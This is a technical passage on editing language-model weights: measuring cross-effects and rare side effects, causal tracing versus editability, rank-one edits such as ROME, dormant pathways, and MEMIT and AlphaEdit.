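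Separation also makes a good setting easier to find. Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by trial and error takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, it takes only about 500, because each dial can be set independently. An engineer adjusting several parts of a network would likewise need fewer attempts if they could judge the effect of each adjustment separately.

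### A table of cross-effects

Near-decomposability limits every coefficient outside the blocks, but an engineer with one edit to make needs much less. A cross-effect is the change in one behavior caused by an edit aimed at another. Ong and colleagues measured a table of these for 67 behaviors, but three invented ones are enough to explain the idea. Each row of this table gives the average effects of one edit:

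| Edit aimed at | Change in brevity | Change in bluntness | Change in use of metric units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bluntness | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Metric units | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose the engineer wants to move the target behavior by at least 0.8 and allows every other behavior to move by at most 0.15. The brevity and metric edits pass, but the bluntness edit fails because it raises brevity by 0.5. So the same network is modular enough for two of these edits but not for the third.

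A single score for the whole network would hide this, because the six cross-effects average 0.13, which is within the tolerance. One number also can't describe how separate brevity and bluntness are, since editing bluntness changes brevity much more than the reverse.

The bluntness edit would pass if brevity were not on the protected list. It would also pass at 30% strength if the engineer only needs to raise bluntness by 0.25 and the edit's effects shrink in proportion to its strength, because it would then raise bluntness by 0.27 and brevity by 0.15.

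There may also be a better edit to bluntness. If effects add, the engineer can apply the bluntness edit and subtract half of the brevity edit:

$$(0.5,\ 0.9,\ 0.1) - 0.5\,(1.0,\ 0.1,\ 0.0) = (0,\ 0.85,\ 0.1).$$

The combined edit meets the original requirements if the effects of its parts add. Effects don't always add, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, so the engineer has to test the combined edit before relying on it.

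### Small averages and rare failures

Each number in the table is an average, and an edit can have a small average effect while doing serious damage on a few inputs. In the earlier example with thresholds, a push of $(1, 0)$ left behavior B unchanged when the stream started at $(0, 0)$ but raised it by 0.6 when the stream started at $(0, 2)$. Suppose 95% of inputs put the stream at the first point and 5% at the second. The average change in B is then $0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.03$. The edit passes with a tolerance of 0.05, even though B changes by twelve times the tolerance on 5% of inputs.

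The same thing can happen in measurements on real networks. Kadu and colleagues reported a median interaction below 1% of the range of the Name Mover's effects for each of their sentence templates, but among individual runs the 90th percentile was 1.85% and the maximum was 6.86%.

An engineer can limit how often the tolerance fails instead of limiting the average:

$$P_{x\sim D}\big(|\Delta_i(e,x)| > \varepsilon_i\big) \le \eta.$$

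The average does provide a weak limit of this kind. If the average size of a change is $m$, changes of size $t$ or more can occur on at most a fraction $m/t$ of inputs. An average of 0.03 therefore allows a change of 0.6 on up to 5% of inputs, which is the share in the example.

Showing that failures are much rarer than this takes many tests. If each independent test fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials, sets this chance equal to $\alpha$ to get the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at confidence $1-\alpha$:

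$$p_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad\text{for } \alpha = 0.05.$$

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is still about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

A clean result is even less informative about whether an edit has made a rare failure more common. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers whether a model's rate of harmful answers is 0.1% or 0.05%. A run of 520 harmless answers multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is very little evidence. An edit could therefore double a failure rate of 0.05%, and a test of this size would probably not reveal it.

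Kaur also points out that a more sensitive scoring rule can help where a larger test is impractical. An engineer can compare an edited model with the original by running both on the same prompt and measuring how much the probability of a bad answer has changed, without waiting for the bad answer to appear.

These calculations all assume that the test inputs resemble the ones the model will receive and are independent of each other. Three hundred paraphrases of one question, for example, provide much less information than 300 unrelated questions.

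### Behaviors nobody listed

Tests detect only the failures they check for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns that a drug trial's report of no adverse effects means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly the researchers looked. If an engineer chooses to protect arithmetic and politeness, 3,000 clean tests of those two behaviors provide no information about whether the edit has made the model worse at French.

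One response is to protect a very general property, such as coherence. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) judged interventions by how often they brought a chosen topic into the output and by how coherent the output remained, which covered grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. On open-ended prompts, the interventions often made the text less coherent, and simple prompting did better. A measure like this can detect many kinds of unanticipated damage, but a fluent, relevant reply with the wrong date would still score well.

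In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) try to put a limit on the probability that the next session with an AI system will contain a type of failure that no earlier session contained. Ecologists estimate a similar probability, the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The classic estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals caught. By the same reasoning, if 20 types of failure have each occurred exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance of a new type in the next session is about 2%.

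Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper bound that stays valid even if the tester checks it after every session and stops as soon as it is low enough. They tried it on records of people working with coding agents. A language model had identified failures in up to 1,033 of the sessions, and they grouped these failures into 538 types. With failures this varied, it took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%.

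The tester can also draw more test inputs from areas where failures seem likely, as long as the calculation corrects for the oversampling. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of ordinary use. If the tester draws 70% of the test inputs from ordinary use and 30% from medical questions, 30.7% of the inputs will be medical. To correct for this, each medical question gets a weight of $0.01/0.307 \approx 0.03$, and every other question gets a weight of $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$. The tester finds medical failures sooner, and the bound still describes ordinary use.

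This approach removes the need to list every failure in advance, but someone or something still has to recognize the failures. For an edit, the tester also has to run the original model on the same inputs, because it may have the same failures without anyone having noticed. Some collateral effects won't look like failures in any single session. One goblin in a metaphor is harmless, and it became a problem in OpenAI's models only because they mentioned goblins repeatedly. To detect a habit like that, the tester has to compare how often different patterns occur across many replies from both models.

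### Changes that ought to follow

Engineers want some changes outside an edit's target. Suppose an engineer edits a model to reflect a colleague's move from London to Tokyo. The model's answer about the colleague's time zone should change too. If the engineer had listed the time zone as a protected behavior, the correct new answer would count as a collateral effect, and an edit that left the time zone as London's would pass.

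The definition can allow for this by giving every behavior $j$ other than the target a wanted change $d_j(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big|\Delta_j(e,x) - d_j(x)\big| \le \varepsilon_j.$$

For a protected behavior, $d_j$ is zero, and for a wanted consequence, it is the change that should follow from the edit. The hard part is choosing these values.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, explain why there is often no clear answer. One reason is that a new fact can be true in several ways. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many possible new addresses and little reason to prefer one.

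Other consequences are matters of degree. Learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Averaging their answers could produce a number that none of them accepts. The consequences of a fact also depend on what the model already believes, and on context that an edit request usually leaves out. A request to make a model complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London" doesn't include the source of the information or the evidence for it.

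Hase and colleagues built an artificial world with known links between facts, such as between where people studied and what job they were likely to have. They trained a small transformer on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate how each answer should change after an edit. The edits nearly always changed the intended fact and had little effect on facts about other people. But when another fact about the same person should also have changed, the edited model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. A test that only penalized unwanted changes would not have detected this failure.

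Some consequences of an edit are easier to specify than others. If an edit teaches a model that a colleague has moved to Tokyo, it should change the model's answer about the colleague's time zone but not about the boiling point of water. The colleague's employer is a harder case, because the move makes a change of employer more likely without settling the matter. An engineer can therefore specify the changes that clearly follow, protect the facts that are clearly unrelated, and give the cases in between a wide tolerance. If even a wide tolerance would be arbitrary, it is better to leave the behavior off the list and report the omission. The edit may then be surgical with respect to the listed behaviors, but no one can say whether it was surgical with respect to the colleague's employer until someone decides what the model should believe about it.

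### Standards for causal claims

Under several recent proposals, researchers would state more carefully what their experiments on network internals establish. Kadu and colleagues propose that researchers who claim a component's effect carries over to other conditions should declare the tested states, the units they average over, and the margins. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* calls for a stated distribution of inputs and of interventions, and for confidence bounds that remain valid if the researcher checks the results during the experiment.

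These requirements do much to solve the problem of rare failures. The bounds work for any score between 0 and 1, so a researcher can score each input 1 if a protected behavior exceeds its tolerance and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is then the failure rate. The method can't guarantee that the researcher chose the right thing to measure, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* acknowledges, so it doesn't help with a behavior that nobody thought to score.

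Other proposals concern explanations. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to say whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one of them, and explain what would change if they failed. For example, someone who patches an activation and credits the effect to one pathway has to assume that the patch didn't activate another. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions. (A larger audit of 30 papers found none either, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so it adds little.)

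An edit is surgical for the stated inputs if it stays within its tolerances on them, even if the engineer has the wrong theory of why it works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) separates claims about control, such as the claim that an edit is surgical, from claims about mechanism.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reply that success on tested inputs may not carry over to others. They want researchers to specify what they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which explanations fit their evidence equally well. How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the task. Steering may only require finding the group of dimensions that a concept occupies, whereas editing one fact requires separating the individual elements within that group. Joshi and colleagues leave open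 whether anyone can predict, before making an edit, which prompts it should affect.

Such predictions would be the best help available with unlisted behaviors, because an engineer who knew everything a component does would know which behaviors to test before changing it. But an experiment on one task shows only what the component does in that task. Even a complete account of the network wouldn't settle which consequences an edit should have, because that also depends on facts outside the network, such as whether the colleague in Tokyo still has the same employer.

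## Where a fact is stored and where it can be edited

To correct a model's answer about one building, an engineer has to decide which weights to change. The natural plan is to identify the components that produce the behavior, a step called localization, and then edit them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) followed this plan in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their edits worked well, but later experiments cast doubt on whether localization was the reason.

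### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching that searches for the activations that carry a fact. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researcher runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The model loses information about which landmark the prompt names, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
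3. In the restoration run, the researcher adds the same noise but sets one activation, at a chosen token and layer, back to its clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

Let $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ be the probabilities of the right answer in the clean run, the corrupted run, and the run that restores activation $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of $h$ are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,h} - P_*.$$

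An activation with a large indirect effect carries enough information about the subject to restore the answer, even though the noise has disturbed the rest of the network.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state to its original value, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The new finding was the effect in the middle layers, several words earlier in the prompt.

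They then restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. One block adds too little to the stream to have much effect alone, so these traces restore about ten neighboring layers at once and can't single out one layer. The researchers also restored a state while holding the MLPs at their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but states in higher layers kept most of theirs, so the MLPs in between must matter.

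From this they proposed that the middle MLPs take in the subject's name and add facts about the subject to the stream, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

### The rank-one edit

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes the output weights of one MLP. The MLP adds $Wk$ to the residual stream, where the vector $k$ holds the neurons' activations and each column of the matrix $W$ holds one neuron's output weights. ROME treats $k$ as a key that identifies the subject and $Wk$ as the value the layer returns for that key.

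Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that training has made $W$ the least-squares solution to $WK \approx V$. To insert a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible, it solves

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

Write $\hat W = W + \Delta$. Since $W$ already minimizes the error, $(WK - V)K^{\top} = 0$, and the squared error splits into a part that doesn't depend on the edit and the part $\lVert \Delta K\rVert^2$. With $C = KK^{\top}$, the problem becomes

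$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^{\top}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta k_* = v_* - Wk_*.$$

The method of Lagrange multipliers gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$ for some vector $\Lambda$, so $\Delta = \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. Putting this into the constraint determines $\Lambda$:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

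The edit has rank one because it adds a multiple of the same vector, $\Lambda$, to every neuron's column. The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the value the engineer wants minus the value the layer supplies now. The matrix $C$ records how strongly the neurons respond, singly and together, across the existing keys. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

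A layer with two neurons shows what $C$ does. Suppose that $k_* = (1, 1)$, that the two neurons respond independently of each other on ordinary text, and that the first responds more strongly, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, so the edit adds 20% of the missing value to the first neuron's column and 80% to the second's. Both neurons have an activation of 1 for this subject, so the two additions sum to the full missing value. An even split would insert the fact just as well but raise the disturbance to the old pairs from 0.8 to 1.25, in units of the missing value's squared length.

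ROME computes the key $k_*$ by averaging the neurons' activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. It then uses gradient descent to find the value $v_*$, an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after a prompt such as "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a landmark.

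This procedure does not require the layer to have stored the old fact. The subtraction $v_* - Wk_*$ replaces whatever the layer output for the subject, even if that output had nothing to do with Seattle.

On 7,500 test edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one every time on the original prompt and 96.4% of the time on rephrased prompts. Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and it carried over to rephrased prompts most often at layer 18, close to where the causal traces peaked. They took this match between the edits and the traces as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

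### Tracing fact by fact

The link between causal tracing and ROME rests on the assumption that an engineer should edit a fact where the model stores it. Their results agreed on average over many facts, but if the assumption is right, they should also agree for individual facts. For example, an edit at layer 6 should work better on facts that tracing locates at layer 6 than on facts it locates at layer 18.

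The turning point came when Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLPs and then used ROME to edit it at nine different layers, one at a time. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

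$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

The average score was 99% at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Yet tracing had placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that engineers normally edited. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in scores each factor could explain:

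| Factors used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Much of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from the last layer, because ROME nearly always succeeded at the others. Scores at those other layers varied too little for tracing to predict much. But Hase and colleagues also tested methods and tasks with more varied results. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%.

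Causal tracing was no more helpful in the version where the edit had to erase a fact, even though knowing the fact's location should be especially useful for that. It helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variance.

Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing, which finds where information about a fact is present during a normal run, is a different problem from editing, which requires a place where a change will alter the answer. Information builds up over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. They still saw some value in tracing, because it had drawn attention to the last subject token, which is a better place to apply ROME than other tokens.

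Tracing may not even find one location per fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced three sentences in GPT-2 XL that all put the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and the traces peaked at layers 12, 16 and 20. An edit has to work for all three sentences, so an engineer who followed the traces would not know which layer to choose. These examples come from a demonstration of a software tool and don't show how often the peaks differ.

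### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models, a newer kind of language model, give a more mixed result. They start with blank tokens in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two such models and tried edits throughout their layers. In both models, tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, and edits there were the most successful, as in ordinary models.

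Across groups of layers, the rank correlation between the average tracing effect and the average success of edits was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA. It was only 0.33 in the other, Dream, because edits continued to work in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. The tracing itself was probably sound, because two other localization methods, one using gradients and one zeroing MLP outputs, each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream.

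The figure for LLaDA is consistent with Hase and colleagues' result because it compares layers, using averages over many facts, whereas the −0.13 compares facts at a single layer. Tracing could therefore lead an engineer to a good region without predicting which facts are easy to edit there. In Dream, tracing also missed much of the good region. Park and Jo chose their layers by trying the edits.

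Editing in a good location did not guarantee success, either. Edits to LLaDA succeeded 92% of the time when the new answer was one token long, but 27% when it was four tokens long. Park and Jo had optimized the edits only for a completely blank answer, but the model passes through partly filled answers while generating a long one. When they included partly filled answers in the optimization and kept the edit in the same layers, success on four-token answers rose to 73%.

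### Dormant pathways

How can an edit succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact? In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues describe one way. A very small network that returns its input $x$ is enough to show it:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad h_3 = 0, \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_3.$$

The network uses only $h_1$. The unit $h_2$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit $h_3$ would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero on every input, so its pathway is dormant.

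Researchers often patch along a single direction instead of replacing a whole activation. If $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $h'$ is the activation from another run, the patch changes $h$ to

$$h + (u \cdot h' - u \cdot h)\,u.$$

Take $u = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and patch from a run on −1 into a run on 1. The patch adds $(0, -1, -1)$:

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
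| Input −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Input 1, patched along $u$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The output changes from 1 to −1, as it would if the researcher had patched $h_1$, but $h_1$ stays the same. Patching $h_2$ alone doesn't change the output because the output doesn't depend on $h_2$, and neither does patching $h_3$ alone, since $h_3$ is zero in both runs. The direction $u$ combines the two, so when $h_2$ differs between the runs, patching along $u$ makes $h_3$ nonzero.

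Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. They used gradient descent to find a direction in the layer-8 MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP activation, which includes this direction, slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They could find effective directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer learned.

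A direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that later attention heads ignore. The method can therefore find directions that the network uses, but a change in the output isn't enough to show that the network uses a given direction.

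The connection with ROME is exact at the patched token. Let $k_*$ be the MLP's neuron activations at the end of "Eiffel Tower", and suppose that a patch from a prompt about the Colosseum adds $su$ to them, where $s$ is a number. The MLP's output becomes

$$W(k_* + su) = Wk_* + sWu.$$

Using this output as $v_*$ in ROME's formula gives a weight edit with the same result at that token. Unlike the patch, the weight edit also acts on every other token, but in tests on GPT-2 XL this made almost no difference to the model's answers. Across 40 pairs of facts, patches along trained directions changed the answers, while patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

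So a rank-one edit requires only that a layer's neuron activations identify the subject and that its output weights can write the new answer into the residual stream. Many MLPs probably meet both conditions, because the stream carries information about the subject past them whether or not they use it. This would explain why ROME worked almost everywhere in GPT-J, although it doesn't prove that each of those edits used a dormant pathway.

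An example from Benz and colleagues also suggests that a model can retrieve an edited fact in an unusual way. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", they converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into token scores after every layer. In the original model, the first token related to South Africa entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24.

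### A cause and a handle

Woodward's condition that an intervention must work through its target explains why a successful edit does not prove where a fact was stored. In the small network, let the target X be $h_1$, the unit that normally determines the output, Y. The patch changes Y without changing X, so it is an intervention on another variable, the activation's component along $u$, rather than on X. Similarly, a ROME edit shows that the edited weights can control the model's answer, but not that they stored the old answer.

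In many localization studies, researchers have edited the component they found and treated a change in behavior as confirmation of the localization. Hase and colleagues point out that this check is incomplete unless the researchers also try the edit elsewhere in the model. If the edit works just as well in places that localization did not pick out, its success doesn't support the localization.

A component can therefore cause a behavior without being a good place to edit it, and the reverse can also be true. For example, changes in a town's reservoir explain changes in its water supply, while the valve outside one house stays open all year and explains none of them. But a plumber who wants to cut off water to that house should close the valve, because draining the reservoir would cut off everyone else too.

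On the interventionist theory, the valve is also a cause of the flow because turning it would change the flow, and $h_3$ is a cause of $y$ for the same reason. But $h_3$ never varies in ordinary runs, so it doesn't account for anything the network normally does. Causal tracing is used to find components that account for normal behavior, while an engineer needs a component where a surgical edit is possible.

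Causal tracing provides an example of a cause that is a poor place to edit. Adding noise to the vectors for the words "Space Needle" stops the model from recalling the city, so those vectors are among the causes of the answer "Seattle". But answers about the tower's height and age depend on the same vectors, so editing them to change the tower's location could also change those answers.

### What localization can still do

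Location still matters. After the patch in the small network, $h_1$ still holds the old value, and any other output that depended on $h_1$ would be unchanged. An edit to a language model could likewise change the answer to one question but leave the old fact available for answering others. A high success rate on the edited prompt wouldn't rule this out.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested whether better localization could prevent this, both in editing and in unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a trained model. One of their datasets links 1,567 athletes to their sports. They distinguished two stages in how a model uses such a fact. Some MLPs look up the sport and add it to the stream while the model processes the athlete's name. Other components later extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing select components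 by their effect on the final answer, so Guo and colleagues expected these methods to tend to select extraction components. Editing those would leave the fact itself in place.

To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the MLPs at the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs toward the new answers, with extra training terms to preserve other facts and general text prediction. For comparison, they applied the same training to components selected by causal tracing, to randomly chosen components, and to the whole model. The restricted edits all covered the same number of weights, except one that trained every MLP.

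Across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, edits to the lookup MLPs were harder to undo and caused fewer side effects. The old answers came back less often when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions. When the researchers retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half, the old answers returned more slowly or not at all. Editing the components selected by causal tracing often worked no better than editing the whole model, and sometimes worse. This is good evidence that localization can make an edit more robust if it finds where the network looks up a fact, not just what affects the answer. But finding the lookup MLPs took manual analysis for each dataset, and the researchers had no independent knowledge of where the facts were stored.

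*LACUNA* (2026) addresses that last difficulty by choosing, before the model sees the data, which weights will store the knowledge. A researcher can then check whether an unlearning method changes the right weights. Scoring localization methods against the output of another such method would only measure whether they agree. The paper also cites a 2025 result that targeting the weights selected by localization does not itself cause unlearning or editing to succeed.

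Other unlearning methods consider the protected behaviors when choosing where to edit. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes two, WAGLE and CLUE. WAGLE selects weights by balancing how much they help with unlearning against how much the model's other abilities depend on them. CLUE looks for the circuits behind both the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep. Both methods come closer than causal tracing to searching for a good place to edit, since a component that matters to the model's other abilities as well as the target is a bad place to edit.

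The choice of layers can also affect how selective a change is. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B new material by training small additions to its weights, either in all layers or only in an early, middle or late quarter of them. The model correctly applied new facts to new kinds of question 20.4% of the time after training in the early layers, 63.1% in the late layers, and 82.0% in all layers. But late-layer training was more selective than all-layer training, with accuracy 23.8 percentage points higher on similar prompts where the new fact shouldn't apply.

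In all five models Ramnauth and Scassellati tested, training the late layers also worked better than training the early ones for applying new facts. But for new words, training the early layers was nearly as effective as training everywhere (97.2% against 99.7% on direct questions and paraphrases) and more selective. These experiments support the view that location matters, though they compared locations by training in each, not by tracing. ROME, however, works well in early and middle layers, so the best location seems to depend on the editing method as well as the fact.

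Later layers can also undo an edit. *User as Engram* (2026) stores facts about a user in lookup tables inside the network, each at its own address. Writing the same facts into an earlier table, with the same effort, cut recall from perfect to about a quarter. The paper attributes the drop to later layers reworking the edit before it reaches the output. This resembles self-repair, though here the layers interfere with something added instead of compensating for something lost.

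*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested edits meant to correct the failures of AI agents, and found that confining the edit to a localized band of layers helped in a Qwen model but hurt in a Gemma model. The directions for the target behavior and for style were nearly orthogonal in the Qwen model, with a cosine of about 0.12, but overlapped more in the Gemma model, with a cosine of about 0.52. This suggested that a localized edit works when the directions are separate, and that overlapping directions need a more distributed one. But the paper's rules for predicting which kind of edit would suit a model failed on further models. For now, an engineer has to try the edit in several places and measure both the target and the protected behaviors each time.

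## Side effects of editing facts in the weights

Editing a fact changes weights that act on every token passing through the layer. ROME gives the layer a new value for one key, the pattern of neuron activations that identifies the edited subject. Many other subjects have keys that overlap with this one.

### How an edit leaks

A layer with two neurons is enough to show the leak. Let its output weights $W$ be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns whatever key it receives. Suppose also that the neurons respond independently and equally strongly on ordinary text, so that $C$ is the identity matrix too. An engineer wants the key $(1, 0)$ to return $(1, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The missing value is $(0, 1)$, and ROME's formula reduces to

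$$\hat W = I + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit also changes the layer's output for an unrelated subject with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.6, 1.4)$. This shift of $(0, 0.6)$ is 60% of the change the engineer wanted for the first subject, because the overlap between the two keys is $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. The key $(0, 1)$ doesn't overlap with $(1, 0)$, so its output stays the same.

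For any $C$, the edit shifts the output for a key $k$ by

$$\Delta k = \alpha(k)\,r, \qquad r = v_* - Wk_*, \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

All the leaks are multiples of the same vector $r$ and differ only in size and sign. If adding $r$ changes the model's answer for the Space Needle from Seattle to London, the edit also pushes the answer toward London for a landmark whose key overlaps positively with the Space Needle's.

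Overlap is sometimes useful, because a paraphrase of the edited prompt produces a slightly different key and the edit should still apply. Ideally, $\alpha$ is near 1 for every way of asking about the edited fact and near 0 for everything else.

Other facts about the same subject are especially hard to leave unchanged. An ordinary language model processes text from left to right, and ROME takes the key at the subject's last token, before the words that specify which fact is needed. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) explains that such a model looks up a fact by the subject and the text before it. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle has a height of" therefore give exactly the same key, and $\alpha$ is 1 for both. Only the choice of value can make the edit change the city without changing the height.

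Several edits to one subject also have to share nearly the same key. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) develops a method for this case and tests how well edited models follow instructions. The method's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 67.3% after 20 sequential edits to 59.2% after 40.

### Protecting the old facts

MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, extends ROME to many facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the main difference. ROME forces the layer to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes the error, which gives a formula for any number of facts. Let the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ be the new keys and values, and the columns of $K_0$ the keys to protect. MEMIT solves

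$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \Delta K_0\rVert^2,$$

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\big(K_1K_1^{\top} + \lambda K_0K_0^{\top}\big)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1.$$

It divides the change among several layers, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes.

The second term of the objective penalizes changes to the old facts. In the two-neuron layer, with $K_0K_0^{\top} = I$ and $\lambda = 1$, the edited key receives only half of the missing value, and the leak to $(0.6, 0.8)$ falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A smaller $\lambda$ inserts more of the fact but also leaks more. The penalty sums the damage over all the protected keys, so it mostly protects directions that those keys use often and gives little protection to a rare fact with an unusual key.

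Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the penalty with a prohibition. They compute a matrix $P$ that projects onto the null space of the protected keys, meaning the directions orthogonal to all of them. Since $PK_0 = 0$, any update of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the layer's output for those keys unchanged:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

With $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits, the update becomes

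$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^{\top}P\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\big)^{-1}.$$

The $I$ comes from a term that limits the size of the update. Without that term, and with $(0.6, 0.8)$ as the only protected key, the two-neuron edit multiplies the missing value by $(1, -0.75)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The edited key still receives the full missing value, and the protected key now receives $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. But the projection has moved the leak to the unprotected key $(0, 1)$, which the original edit left alone and which now shifts by $-0.75$ times the missing value. If the engineer protects $(0, 1)$ as well, no edit is left, as the span condition implies.

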